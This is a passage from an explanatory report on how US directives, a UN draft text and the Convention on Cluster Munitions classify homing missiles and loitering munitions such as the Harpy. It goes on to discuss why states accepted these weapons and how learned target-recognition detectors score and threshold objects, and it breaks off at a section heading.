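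The missile incidents show that decoys, lost signals and mistaken identity can each send a self-guiding weapon to the wrong place, even when a person has chosen the target. But the missiles were in the air for minutes, and in the three better documented cases a pilot had picked out a ship or a radar before firing, so the incidents also can't establish how often a weapon that searches for hours would make the same mistakes. To establish that, a government would have to release its launch records, with the intended target of each weapon and an inspection of what it hit.

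## Where do the rules separate homing missiles from autonomous weapons?

Governments have written rules for these weapons without knowing how often the weapons hit the wrong target. The main texts classify a weapon by how much a person contributes to choosing its target, and they do not require an operator link. On that basis, the Javelin is clearly a homing missile and the Harpy is almost as clearly an autonomous weapon. The Harpoon and a HARM fired at a suspected radar site are harder to classify because the answer depends on what the crew knew at launch and which text applies.

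### The American definitions

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023, governs how the US armed forces develop, buy and use weapons with autonomous functions. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A weapon that meets this definition is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

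The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually. Its examples of manual guidance are laser- and wire-guided weapons, so it does not cover the TOW and presumably would not have covered the Bullpup.

The definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions if they rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the ones an operator selected. The wording is almost the same in the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

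Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how its crew uses it. Two crews could fire identical Harpoons, but only a crew that first checked the area for other ships would clearly meet the condition.

The passage sets no minimum probability. It requires crews to do the best they can, which may be poor when their information is old. The National Research Council calculated that a weapon with a simple seeker might need a new position report every 30 seconds to find the right object nine times in ten. A crew whose last report was ten minutes old could follow every procedure and still be likely to hit something else.

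The condition also applies only at the moment the seeker switches on. That is reasonable for a missile that turns on its radar a few kilometres from a ship, because little can enter the seeker's search area in the remaining seconds, but less reasonable for a weapon that keeps searching. For example, the later Harpoon that flies a cloverleaf pattern until its fuel runs out could meet the condition when its radar comes on and then attack a ship that arrived afterwards.

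### Placing the four weapons

The directive names no weapons, so anyone who applies it has to interpret it.

The Javelin is easy to classify because the missile only follows the vehicle its gunner picked. The directive lists this kind of terminal guidance among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself.

A Harpoon fired at a located ship is semi-autonomous if the crew tries to keep other ships out of the area the missile's seeker will search. A bearing-only launch less clearly qualifies. The missile's radar would sweep a strip about 20 kilometres wide from the start, covering about 1,200 square kilometres in a 60-kilometre flight. The crew could still meet the condition if an aircraft had just searched that strip and found one ship. If nobody has searched it, the crew has chosen only a direction, and the missile will attack whatever ship its radar detects and locks onto.

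A HARM fired at a suspected site may or may not count as an autonomous weapon, depending on what the crew knows about the site. If reconnaissance aircraft photographed a battery there that morning, the crew has selected an individual target, even though its radar is silent at launch. If the crew is firing into a valley because it would be a good place for a battery, they have selected only a type of radar and an area for the missile to search. Under the 2023 directive, a type of target is not a specific target group, so on its plain wording the missile is autonomous in this second case. But it would be odd for the Pentagon to treat one of the missile's standard firing modes as a different class of weapon, and nothing in the directive suggests that its drafters intended this.

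The Harpy's crew also selects types of radar and an area. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay on the law and security website Just Security, calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the directive. The hedge is fair because a crew could launch a Harpy at one known radar on a concrete tower and draw the attack area so tightly that it contained no other matching radar. That launch would be much like a homing missile shot. But a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it is meant to engage only selected targets, and IAI sells the Harpy for use without prior intelligence on the target's location, so in its normal use the Harpy is autonomous.

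### How far can a "specific target group" stretch?

The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group of potential targets and gives three examples: a particular flight of aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a particular model of tank or aircraft.

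Even so, the choice of group can change what counts as a mistake. In Becker's example of a carrier with eight escorts, a seeker that accepts any ship has a 41 per cent chance of getting past the escorts and attacks one of them the other 59 per cent of the time. Those attacks are mistakes if the operator selected only the carrier, but not if the operator selected the whole flotilla. The directive allows either description, even though the missile and the circumstances are the same.

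A group of targets can also break up before an attack reaches it. The Just Security essay describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The author considers it uncertain whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and says this would arguably break the link to the original human decision.

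A tank moving at ten metres per second can travel 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 450 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank there has no obvious way of telling whether it was in the formation or came from another unit with the same tanks. A tank from another unit may be a lawful target, but the operator did not select it.

Under the widest reading, an operator could define a group by type and area together, such as every missile-guidance radar inside a 20-kilometre square during the next two hours. Supporters of this reading could argue that an operator has set definite limits on such a group. But it would make the Harpy semi-autonomous, and it would leave very few weapons in the autonomous class, because almost every weapon has some target profile and a limited range. The directive's examples also count against this reading,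 since a "particular" formation is one that somebody has already found.

The 2023 definition therefore excludes the broadest target descriptions, but it does not specify how old a sighting can be or how far a group can spread and still count as the group the operator chose. The CBU-105 is a narrow case, because its skeets select targets from a group of vehicles that a person has just chosen, in an area only a few hundred metres across.

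### What the classification changes

The directive does not prohibit either class. Weapons in both classes need a legal review and realistic testing, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when to use force. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase is flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

Semi-autonomous weapons go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

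Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment rather than people. The 2023 version extends this exemption to the defence of unmanned vehicles. Another covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. A Harpy would not qualify for either exemption, because nobody supervises it and it attacks enemy radars with an explosive warhead.

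To buy the Harpy, US military officials would have to show the reviewers that the weapon would finish its attack within a time and an area that matched the commander's intentions, and that its design and planned use took account of the risk to anything that was not a target. Before fielding it, they would also have to show that engineers could reprogram it quickly if it did not work as intended, and that someone would watch for changes in the environment that might cause failures. An emitter library could meet the reprogramming requirement fairly easily, since engineers can edit its entries.

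The reviewers could approve the Harpy even though it has no operator link. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the intended time or area, the directive requires it to end the attack or get more input from an operator. A weapon with no link can meet this requirement by destroying itself.

The 2023 version also omits the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets when communications failed. In practice the change may be small, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and so still needs senior approval, as it would have under the old text. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what a semi-autonomous weapon should do when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

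The Department of Defense's rules are worded inconsistently for weapons with more than one mode. Its statement of policy exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to be autonomous. The flow chart that accompanies the rules exempts any weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. IAI offers the Mini Harpy with an autonomous mode and a mode with a person in control, so it would not be exempt under the statement of policy. It might be exempt under the flow chart if the buyer promised never to use the autonomous mode.

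Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, an American loitering drone that can find and track targets by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If a promise about how a weapon will be used is enough to determine its class, a military could change the class later by changing its orders. The directive tries to prevent this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

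The Harpoon and the HARM entered service long before the 2012 directive, so no senior official had to approve them under it. But if firing a HARM into an unsearched valley counts as using an autonomous weapon, a commander who orders that today needs approval. Upgrading either missile into an autonomous weapon would also require the full review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived in this way. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every weapon.

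Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the 2023 revision made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre thought the main improvement was practical, because the old text required a review without explaining how to get one. For homing missiles, though, the definition of a target group was more than a refinement, because before 2023 an officer could at least have argued that all the radars of one type were a specific group.

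### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and some of the new policy may never become public.

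The memorandum aims broadly to speed up the military's adoption of AI and does not mention homing munitions, acquisition baskets or target groups. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Pentagon order earlier in the year had implied that the department would reassess its existing restraints on AI. That makes a looser directive plausible, but it does little to show whether or how the department would change the passage on fire-and-forget missiles, which already gives the armed forces a good deal of freedom.

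The White House memorandum could make the rules stricter by requiring all AI that the military adopts to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Nobody can correct a missile in flight if it has no operator link. If the requirement applies to each flight, a fire-and-forget missile with learned target recognition cannot meet it, but if it applies to the recognition software over its service life, the military could comply by withdrawing or retraining a model after a bad result. The memorandum does not specify which is meant. The 2023 directive raises the same problem, because it adopts the principle that people should be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

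The public argument has been about whether a person stays involved at all. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That describes the policy poorly, because it defines weapons with no operator involvement after activation and sets out how to get them approved. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

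The U.S. Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. Such reports could supply some of the missing evidence about how often these weapons hit the wrong target. But if the requirement covers only autonomous weapons, it would exclude accidents like the one in Sofia, in which a pilot fired a HARM at a radar that had locked on to the aircraft. A separate bill before Congress, S. 4697, has its own definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system. If Congress put a definition into law, the Pentagon could not change it simply by revising its directive.

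CSIS analysts would draw the line differently. They argue that the software that combines sensor reports and assigns targets should also count as a weapon system, and that people overlook it when they apply the definition to the drone or missile. If such software picks a radar and assigns a HARM to it without human approval, the missile looks semi-autonomous when examined alone, because it attacks an individual target chosen before launch. But no operator selected that target, so the existing words "selected by an operator" already exclude this arrangement from the semi-autonomous category, provided that reviewers examine the software as well as the missile.

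### The UN draft

The GGE's draft text of 18 December 2025 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening as it does so. The draft has no legal force, and the negotiating states have agreed its wording only provisionally. They have two more years to work on it after the November 2026 conference.

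The GGE on LAWS adds, in subparagraph 1A of its draft, that a system is not excluded just because a person sets the target's parameters. This describes the Harpy well, because its crew loads only parameters before launch. A Javelin gunner picks out one particular vehicle, so the Javelin is outside the draft's description.

The Harpoon is harder to classify under the draft than under the American directive, because the draft has no passage about acquisition baskets. One could argue that the crew selected the ship and the missile merely finds it again. One could also argue that the crew set parameters, a position and a distance for switching on the radar, and that the missile selects a ship when it accepts an echo. The draft's wording supports the second argument because it refers to what a system "can" do, and a Harpoon can pick one of several ships whether or not its crew meant it to have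 a choice. The draft is more likely to cover a HARM fired at a suspected site, particularly if nobody knows whether a battery is there.

| | US directive (2023) | Extra senior review for a new US weapon? | GGE draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin | Semi-autonomous | No | Outside |
| Harpoon fired at a located ship | Semi-autonomous, if the crew tries to keep other ships out of the basket | No | Open to argument |
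| HARM fired at a suspected site | Semi-autonomous if someone has found a particular battery, otherwise probably autonomous | Only if autonomous | Probably inside |
| Harpy in normal use | Autonomous | Yes | Inside |

Subparagraph 1C of the draft leaves room for states to exclude certain types of system later. One possible exclusion is for systems when personnel determine the specific target or group of targets. This would bring the draft close to the American position, since it would no longer cover an ordinary Harpoon shot but would still cover the Harpy. States would also face the American problem of deciding what counts as a group. Without a definition at least as tight as the Pentagon's, a state could describe all the radars in a province as one group and exempt a weapon that hunted them for hours.

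A weapon that fits the draft's description would not be illegal for that reason alone. The draft prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the rest, under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement.

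The Harpy could satisfy much of this. It carries one warhead, searches an area that people chose, and compares signals with a fixed library. Its long search would be harder to defend, and so would any library entry that an airport radar could match, because the draft would limit these weapons to military objects. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so self-destruction can replace an operator link, as in the American directive.

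### The exemption for some cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a binding treaty that states adopted in 2008. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
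- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as its battery, runs out.

The Javelin, Harpoon, HARM and Harpy each carry a single warhead, so the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not affect them. The treaty is still relevant because it exempts weapons such as the BONUS artillery shell, which releases submunitions that select their own targets.

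According to the article, the conditions are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Traditional cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets that explode wherever they land, or fail to explode and can kill people years later. A submunition that fires only when it detects a vehicle is an improvement, so the treaty makes automatic target detection a condition of the exemption.

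None of the treaty's conditions concerns a person's role. The treaty does not require a submunition to have an operator link, or a person to select a particular vehicle. It also sets no standard for how well the sensors must distinguish a tank from a bus, and no limit on how long they may search. A BONUS submunition searches only while it falls, but the treaty does not require this. Whoever fires the shell must still follow the general law of war, including the duty to verify targets.

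The exemption is good evidence that states were willing to keep a weapon that picks its own target when it replaced something worse. It is weaker evidence that they found letting a machine select targets acceptable in itself, because the article is about other dangers.

The treaty and the American directive can also lead to different results for the same weapon. The CBU-105 releases 40 submunitions, far more than the treaty allows, so member states cannot legally use it. The United States has not joined the treaty. Under the directive's definitions, the CBU-105 would probably be semi-autonomous, like the Javelin, because a person selects the group of vehicles.

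## Why did states accept these weapons?

Armed forces had used homing weapons for almost 70 years before the Pentagon first defined an autonomous weapon, so official definitions cannot explain why governments accepted homing weapons. Most of the reasons writers now give come from a debate that intensified in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report against autonomous weapons. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher credit the report with starting "a lively and important debate" among lawyers. The reasons are therefore better evidence of how people defend or criticise these weapons today than of what anyone thought in 1943 or 1985.

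### Six reasons

One reason is that a person chose the target. Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the Pentagon's 2012 directive, argued this in a 2014 Just Security essay. He wrote that a pilot who fires a homing missile has still decided to attack that particular aircraft, even if nobody can recall the missile and the pilot knows the target only from computer readings.

The weapon also acts for a short time and in a small area. Scharre noted that the CBU-105 is in the air so briefly that a pilot could hardly use it except against vehicles the pilot already knows about. Bode and Watts are much more critical of these weapons, but they too regard short flights and small areas as safeguards, since they want states to limit how long and over how large an area loitering munitions may operate.

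Other arguments concern the target. Lawyers call some objects military objectives by nature, because their character is military however they are being used. A bridge, by contrast, becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use. Bode and Watts think it may be reasonable to program a weapon to treat an armoured vehicle as a military objective, because civilians are unlikely to be using one. The argument is even stronger for a missile-guidance radar, because the signal that reveals it is part of how it guides missiles.

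Simplicity is another defence, because engineers can test a simple mechanism and predict what it will do. Scharre argued that people generally leave mines out of the debate because a mine is simple and whoever laid it knows where it is. But a soldier can predict that a mine will explode under the next vehicle without knowing whose vehicle that will be. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, points to the serious humanitarian problems that landmines have caused.

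Some people find a weapon easier to accept if it attacks equipment instead of people. Human Rights Watch observes that the Pentagon's directive recognises this difference mainly by loosening the rules for weapons aimed at equipment, and concedes that such an exception may be legitimate. One argument for the distinction is that a sensor may not detect that a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A radar cannot surrender, but its crew may be sitting beside it when the warhead explodes, so a weapon whose sensor looks only for equipment may still kill people.

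The last reason is that the weapons were in service before anyone debated autonomy. This may explain why nobody had to defend them, but it doesn't justify them. Governments held their first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, according to Scharre. By then, homing torpedoes had existed for 71 years and the Harpy had been on the market for about two decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticizes the debate for often treating autonomy as a future problem.

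### Accepted for different reasons

| Reason | Javelin | Harpoon fired at a located ship | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chose the target | Yes, by looking at it | Usually | No, only a type of radar and an area |
| Brief action in a small area | 14 seconds, about 35 metres across, at a range of 2,000 metres | At least 5 minutes and about 64 square kilometres in the earlier example | At least two and a half hours, in an area the crew sets |
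| Target military by nature | The gunner has to judge | Not reliably, since a merchant ship can return a similar echo | Yes for missile-guidance radars, less clearly for search radars |
| Simple enough to test | Largely | Largely | Largely, since engineers write the library |
| Attacks equipment | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| In service before the debate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main argument for fire-and-forget missiles is that a person chooses the target and the flight is short. A Javelin's seeker would follow a bus as readily as a tank, so the argument depends on the gunner, who identified the vehicle seconds earlier. The argument is weaker for the Harpoon, because its crew relies on a prediction of where the target ship will be.

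That defence does not apply to the Harpy, because no person chose the radar and the weapon may search for hours. The case for the Harpy depends on the kind of target it attacks and how simply it recognises that target. This recognition works well only if the weapon's library of radar signals leaves out those that resemble civilian ones.

The weapons also differ in how many states accepted them. Nearly every military uses homing munitions, according to Scharre, while the Harpy has five known users. A government that buys Javelins has accepted that nobody can stop the missile after launch, but that doesn't mean it has accepted that a weapon may choose its own target. People who say that states have "accepted autonomy" for decades often combine the wide use of homing munitions with the Harpy's independence, as if both described the same weapon.

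### What legal reviewers would have asked

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, gave governments an occasion to examine these reasons. It requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, does not bind several relevant states. The United States has not joined the protocol. It reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but does not consider Article 36 customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty. Israel, India and Turkey have not joined either, so of the Harpy's five known users, only China and South Korea have this treaty obligation.

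The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a paper for the UN talks, sets out what a legal review of a weapon should cover. It says lawyers should ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether anyone could use it while distinguishing military from civilian targets and avoiding excessive harm to civilians. They should use realistic tests to learn what it is likely to do in different conditions, and review it again if armed forces plan to use it in a significantly different way. By that standard, a plan to fire a HARM into an unsearched valley would need its own review if the original one had assumed that the radar's location was known.

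The paper also suggests comparing a weapon that has new autonomous functions with existing lawful weapons. This method is sensible, but it lets each accepted weapon make the next one easier to approve. Lawyers could approve the Harpy because its seeker works much like a HARM's, and later approve another weapon because it resembles the Harpy. Comparing only the seekers would leave out the Harpy's much longer flight and how little its crew knows at launch.

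Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings. The American paper encourages states to share legal reviews of particular weapons "where appropriate", but gives no example for a homing missile or a loitering munition. Without such a review, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers considered, for instance, which civilian radars might be transmitting during a Harpy's flight.

The Pentagon's separate senior review of autonomous weapons has produced little to study either. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

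### Did practice lower the standard?

Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts, who study how military technology affects international norms, doubt that governments ever made a considered decision to accept these weapons. A norm here is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. Scholars usually study norms that governments create by arguing in public, as they did over nuclear weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Bode and Huelss argue that norms also form when armed forces develop, test and use weapons.

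They distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what works. They worry that procedural norms gradually determine what fundamental norms require. Suppose a navy stops requiring crews to guide missiles to the target because guiding them endangers the crews. When diplomats ask years later how much human control is enough, the navy's practice has already set a standard that nobody debated.

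The most detailed evidence comes from air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures that brought down civilian and military aircraft. They found that operators had gone from controlling these systems to supervising them, often without enough time or understanding to question the software's output. Armed forces changed some tactics but did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation. Bode and Watts argued that this created an unspoken norm of accepting a smaller human role. In 2023 they extended the argument to loitering munitions, concluding that these had set precedents nobody had openly acknowledged or scrutinised.

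The American government interprets the same history differently. In a 2020 paper, it said that states have decades of practice with autonomous functions. It went further in a 2024 submission to the UN, saying that states had long used weapons that can select and engage targets "without legal controversy". This is a serious argument because states' behavior is evidence of how they understand the law. The American position does not treat every use as lawful. Under the 2020 paper, a commander who uses such a weapon has to consider how reliably it identifies targets and which civilians might be in the area while it operates.

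The American examples are poorly chosen for the hardest case. The 2024 submission names the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and homing missiles that lock on after launch. People supervise the air defence systems, and the Pentagon's directive treats the missiles as semi-autonomous if their crews use them properly. The passage does not mention the Harpy, which does what critics worry about most. Elsewhere the submission calls weapons that select and engage targets "fundamentally different from other weapons", which makes an ordinary homing missile a weak precedent for them.

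The critics' account also has a weakness, because a standard can fall only if it was once higher. A Javelin gunner has less control after firing than a Bullpup pilot had, but no less than a gunner firing an ordinary shell. Scharre made a similar point in the second part of his Just Security essay. A campaign group had proposed a minimum standard for human control that included a way to stop an attack quickly, and he thought a strict reading of it would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult".

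Many later loitering munitions gave the operator back a say over each attack. Bode and Watts acknowledge this but argue that an exhausted soldier under fire may approve whatever the software suggests. The air defence failures make that plausible, but they do not show how often it happens with loitering munitions, whose operators may have more time.

### The quarrel over China's Harpys

A dispute between the United States and Israel in 2004 and 2005 is a test of both accounts, because American officials had a strong motive to find fault with the Harpy.

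Israel negotiated the sale of Harpys to China in the mid-1990s and told the United States, which disliked the deal but did not explicitly object, according to *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005). By 1999 Israel had reportedly sold China about 100 Harpys for between $55 million and $70 million, though a Pentagon report cited by The Washington Times (2005) dates the sale to 2001. American officials later spotted the weapons in Chinese military exercises opposite Taiwan.

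The quarrel began after China sent Harpy components back to Israel in 2004. Israel said it was doing routine maintenance, but the Pentagon believed Israel was secretly upgrading the weapons. According to Shichor, the upgrade may have included sensors that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off. An Israeli analyst quoted in Globes' *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal* dismissed the components as "a few small, unimportant spare parts" and blamed the quarrel on a grudge between two senior officials.

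The United States suspended Israel's part in developing a new fighter, Arms Control Today reported. Washington also demanded details of more than 60 Israeli deals with China, according to a newspaper report relayed by AFP (2005). The two defence ministries settled the matter in August 2005 with a classified agreement.

American officials feared that the upgraded Harpys would help China attack American and Taiwanese forces. The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties* reports that they also suspected the work involved sensitive American technology, although Shichor writes that the Harpy contained none. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon official at the centre of the quarrel, later explained the dispute as part of a worldwide concern about China's military build-up.

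None of these objections is about a weapon choosing its own target. Shichor's account uses "autonomous" only to describe how the Harpy works, and Globes does not use the word.

The officials' silence about autonomy is not very surprising. They wanted to keep an effective weapon away from a rival, and complaining about its autonomy would also have meant criticising Israel's own Harpys and the similar weapons that the United States had tried to build in the 1980s. But the upgrade they feared was also relevant to control. A radar's crew can interrupt a Harpy's attack by switching the radar off, and they might lose that option if the Harpy could find silent radars. In the reported exchanges, officials treated this only as a military threat.

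The dispute fits the American claim that these weapons caused no legal controversy, since even people angry about the Harpy did not question its legality. It also makes that claim less impressive, because nobody appears to have considered the Harpy's autonomy and judged it acceptable. Bode, Huelss and Watts seem right that the weapon escaped scrutiny, but the episode does not support their further claim that its use lowered a standard, because no one cited the Harpy as an example of adequate human control.

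### Scharre's puzzle

In 2014 Scharre asked why so few states had built weapons like the Harpy, which others might have been expected to copy if it was useful and lawful. At least eight countries had fielded or were developing systems that automatically shoot down rockets fired at vehicles, but the Harpy was the only weapon he knew of that searched a wide area and attacked what it found. The closest to it was the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service. When a ship passes, the mine releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. The United States had retired its own mines of this type.

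SIPRI later counted four such loitering munitions, and others have since appeared in China and Taiwan. This makes the puzzle a little smaller than it looked, but it still needs an explanation.

Scharre first suggested that armed forces did not know how to use these weapons. American naval officers told him that this was why the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had left service. Their ships had no good way to learn where to fire it, and if they had known where a Soviet ship was, they could have used an ordinary homing missile. A search weapon is therefore most useful when a crew knows enough to choose an area but not enough to choose a target. This is uncommon at sea but normal in attacks on air defences, where a crew may know roughly where the radars are but not when they will transmit. That may be why search weapons succeeded against radars and almost nowhere else.

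Cost made the problem worse, since a munition that finds nothing is usually lost. Britain's Fire Shadow, a loitering munition tested between 2008 and 2011, was an expensive failure. Watts reports in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the army cancelled plans to send it to Afghanistan in 2012 because of doubts about its reliability. The government later wrote off £95 million.

Even an affordable weapon can worry the people who have to use it. Scharre argued that commanders would have to trust a machine to tell targets apart and to take account of everything relevant to the decision. They would worry about killing civilians or their own side and about accidentally starting a wider conflict. A communications link reduces those risks and lets the crew redirect the weapon, so armed forces have practical reasons to want one. LOCAAS is the best example of this worry, because it passed its tests but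 officials still feared it would attack the wrong target.

Moral restraint is hard to separate from this kind of distrust. An air force that rejects a weapon because it might hit a bus could be acting on principle or protecting its reputation. SIPRI cites controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for several cancellations. But Watts points to reliability problems with the Fire Shadow, and Tacit Rainbow suffered from rising costs and competition from the HARM.

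Of the four explanations, doctrine and cost explain most of the known cancellations, and distrust explains the cancellation of LOCAAS. Clear evidence of restraint would be a state giving up a search weapon it considered useful, affordable and reliable, but none of these cases quite fits.

### What has changed since 2014

Fewer than ten countries made loitering munitions in 2017, but nearly 24 did by mid-2022, according to an article by Bode and Watts. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) puts the number of armed forces using them at 15 or more. Now that these weapons are common, cost is a much weaker explanation for why states accept them than it was.

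Unlike the Harpy, though, most of these weapons are supposed to have an operator approve each attack. Their spread shows that armed forces wanted weapons that could wait over a battlefield, but not that they wanted those weapons to choose targets alone. Kayser attributes the operator's role to the number and variety of civilians and civilian objects on land, combined with uncertainty about where and when such a weapon will strike.

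The targets have changed as well. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued in 2023, 14 were designed for use against people, and companies advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Manufacturers cannot defend a weapon that attacks people by saying that it attacks only equipment or that its targets are military by nature. They instead point to the operator who approves the attack, much as defenders of the Javelin point to the gunner.

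That defence holds only while an operator chooses the targets. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, has said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". In October 2022 a Ukrainian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, said Ukraine was already conducting fully robotic operations "without human intervention".

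## How does learned target recognition work, and which weapons use it?

A drone that chooses its own targets is only as reliable as the software that recognises them. When the sensor is a camera, that software is usually a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network on images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled its type. A training program compares the network's output with those labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, repeating this many thousands of times. Once the weapon is in service, the weights normally stay the same until engineers retrain the network.

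### From an image to a decision

A detector is a network that finds objects in an image and names them. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* that detectors in the widely used YOLO family are fast enough for live video because they process the whole image at once, producing boxes around objects and probabilities for each object's class. Software for radar images first locates possible targets and then classifies them, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

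Suppose a detector knows three classes. For one box, the network produces the numbers 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. A common formula turns them into scores that add up to 1:

score for a class = e^(its number) / (sum of e^(number) over all the classes)

The tank's score is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.84. The truck gets 0.11 and the bus 0.04.

A threshold then turns the score into a decision. With the threshold at 0.8, the weapon treats the object as a tank, but at 0.9 it does not. A lower threshold finds more of the real tanks but also accepts more objects that are not tanks. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of only 0.35 when they had a detector draw boxes on training images. That low a threshold was workable because people then checked the images and corrected the mistakes. Nobody can correct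 the mistakes of a weapon that has no operator link, so its users have reason to set the threshold higher and accept that it will miss more targets.

The formula only compares the known classes with each other, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that the detector is right 84 per cent of the time. If the camera films a combine harvester, which was in none of the training images, the network might produce 3 for tank and 0 for truck and bus. The harvester's score as a tank would then be 0.91, higher than the real tank's. Designers can add a class for "anything else", but then they need training images that represent everything else the weapon might meet.

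### Features nobody wrote down

To find out what makes a learned detector respond, engineers have to test it on images. They cannot read this from the network's weights the way they can read an emitter library to see which signals will match it. Sari calls the features a detector relies on "proxy features" because they stand in for whatever makes the object a lawful target.

Some of those features may not belong to the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on a public set of radar images that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Each image shows one of ten types of military vehicle on open ground. A network trained on the whole images identified 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. When Shaya blacked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the network, it still identified 73 per cent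 correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differed enough for the network to tell the types apart.

When Shaya did the reverse and showed the network only the vehicles, it got 98.5 per cent right. The vehicles were therefore recognisable on their own, but a network trained on whole images could score well without using them. An engineer who saw only the 99 per cent score could not tell whether the network had relied on the vehicles.

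### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

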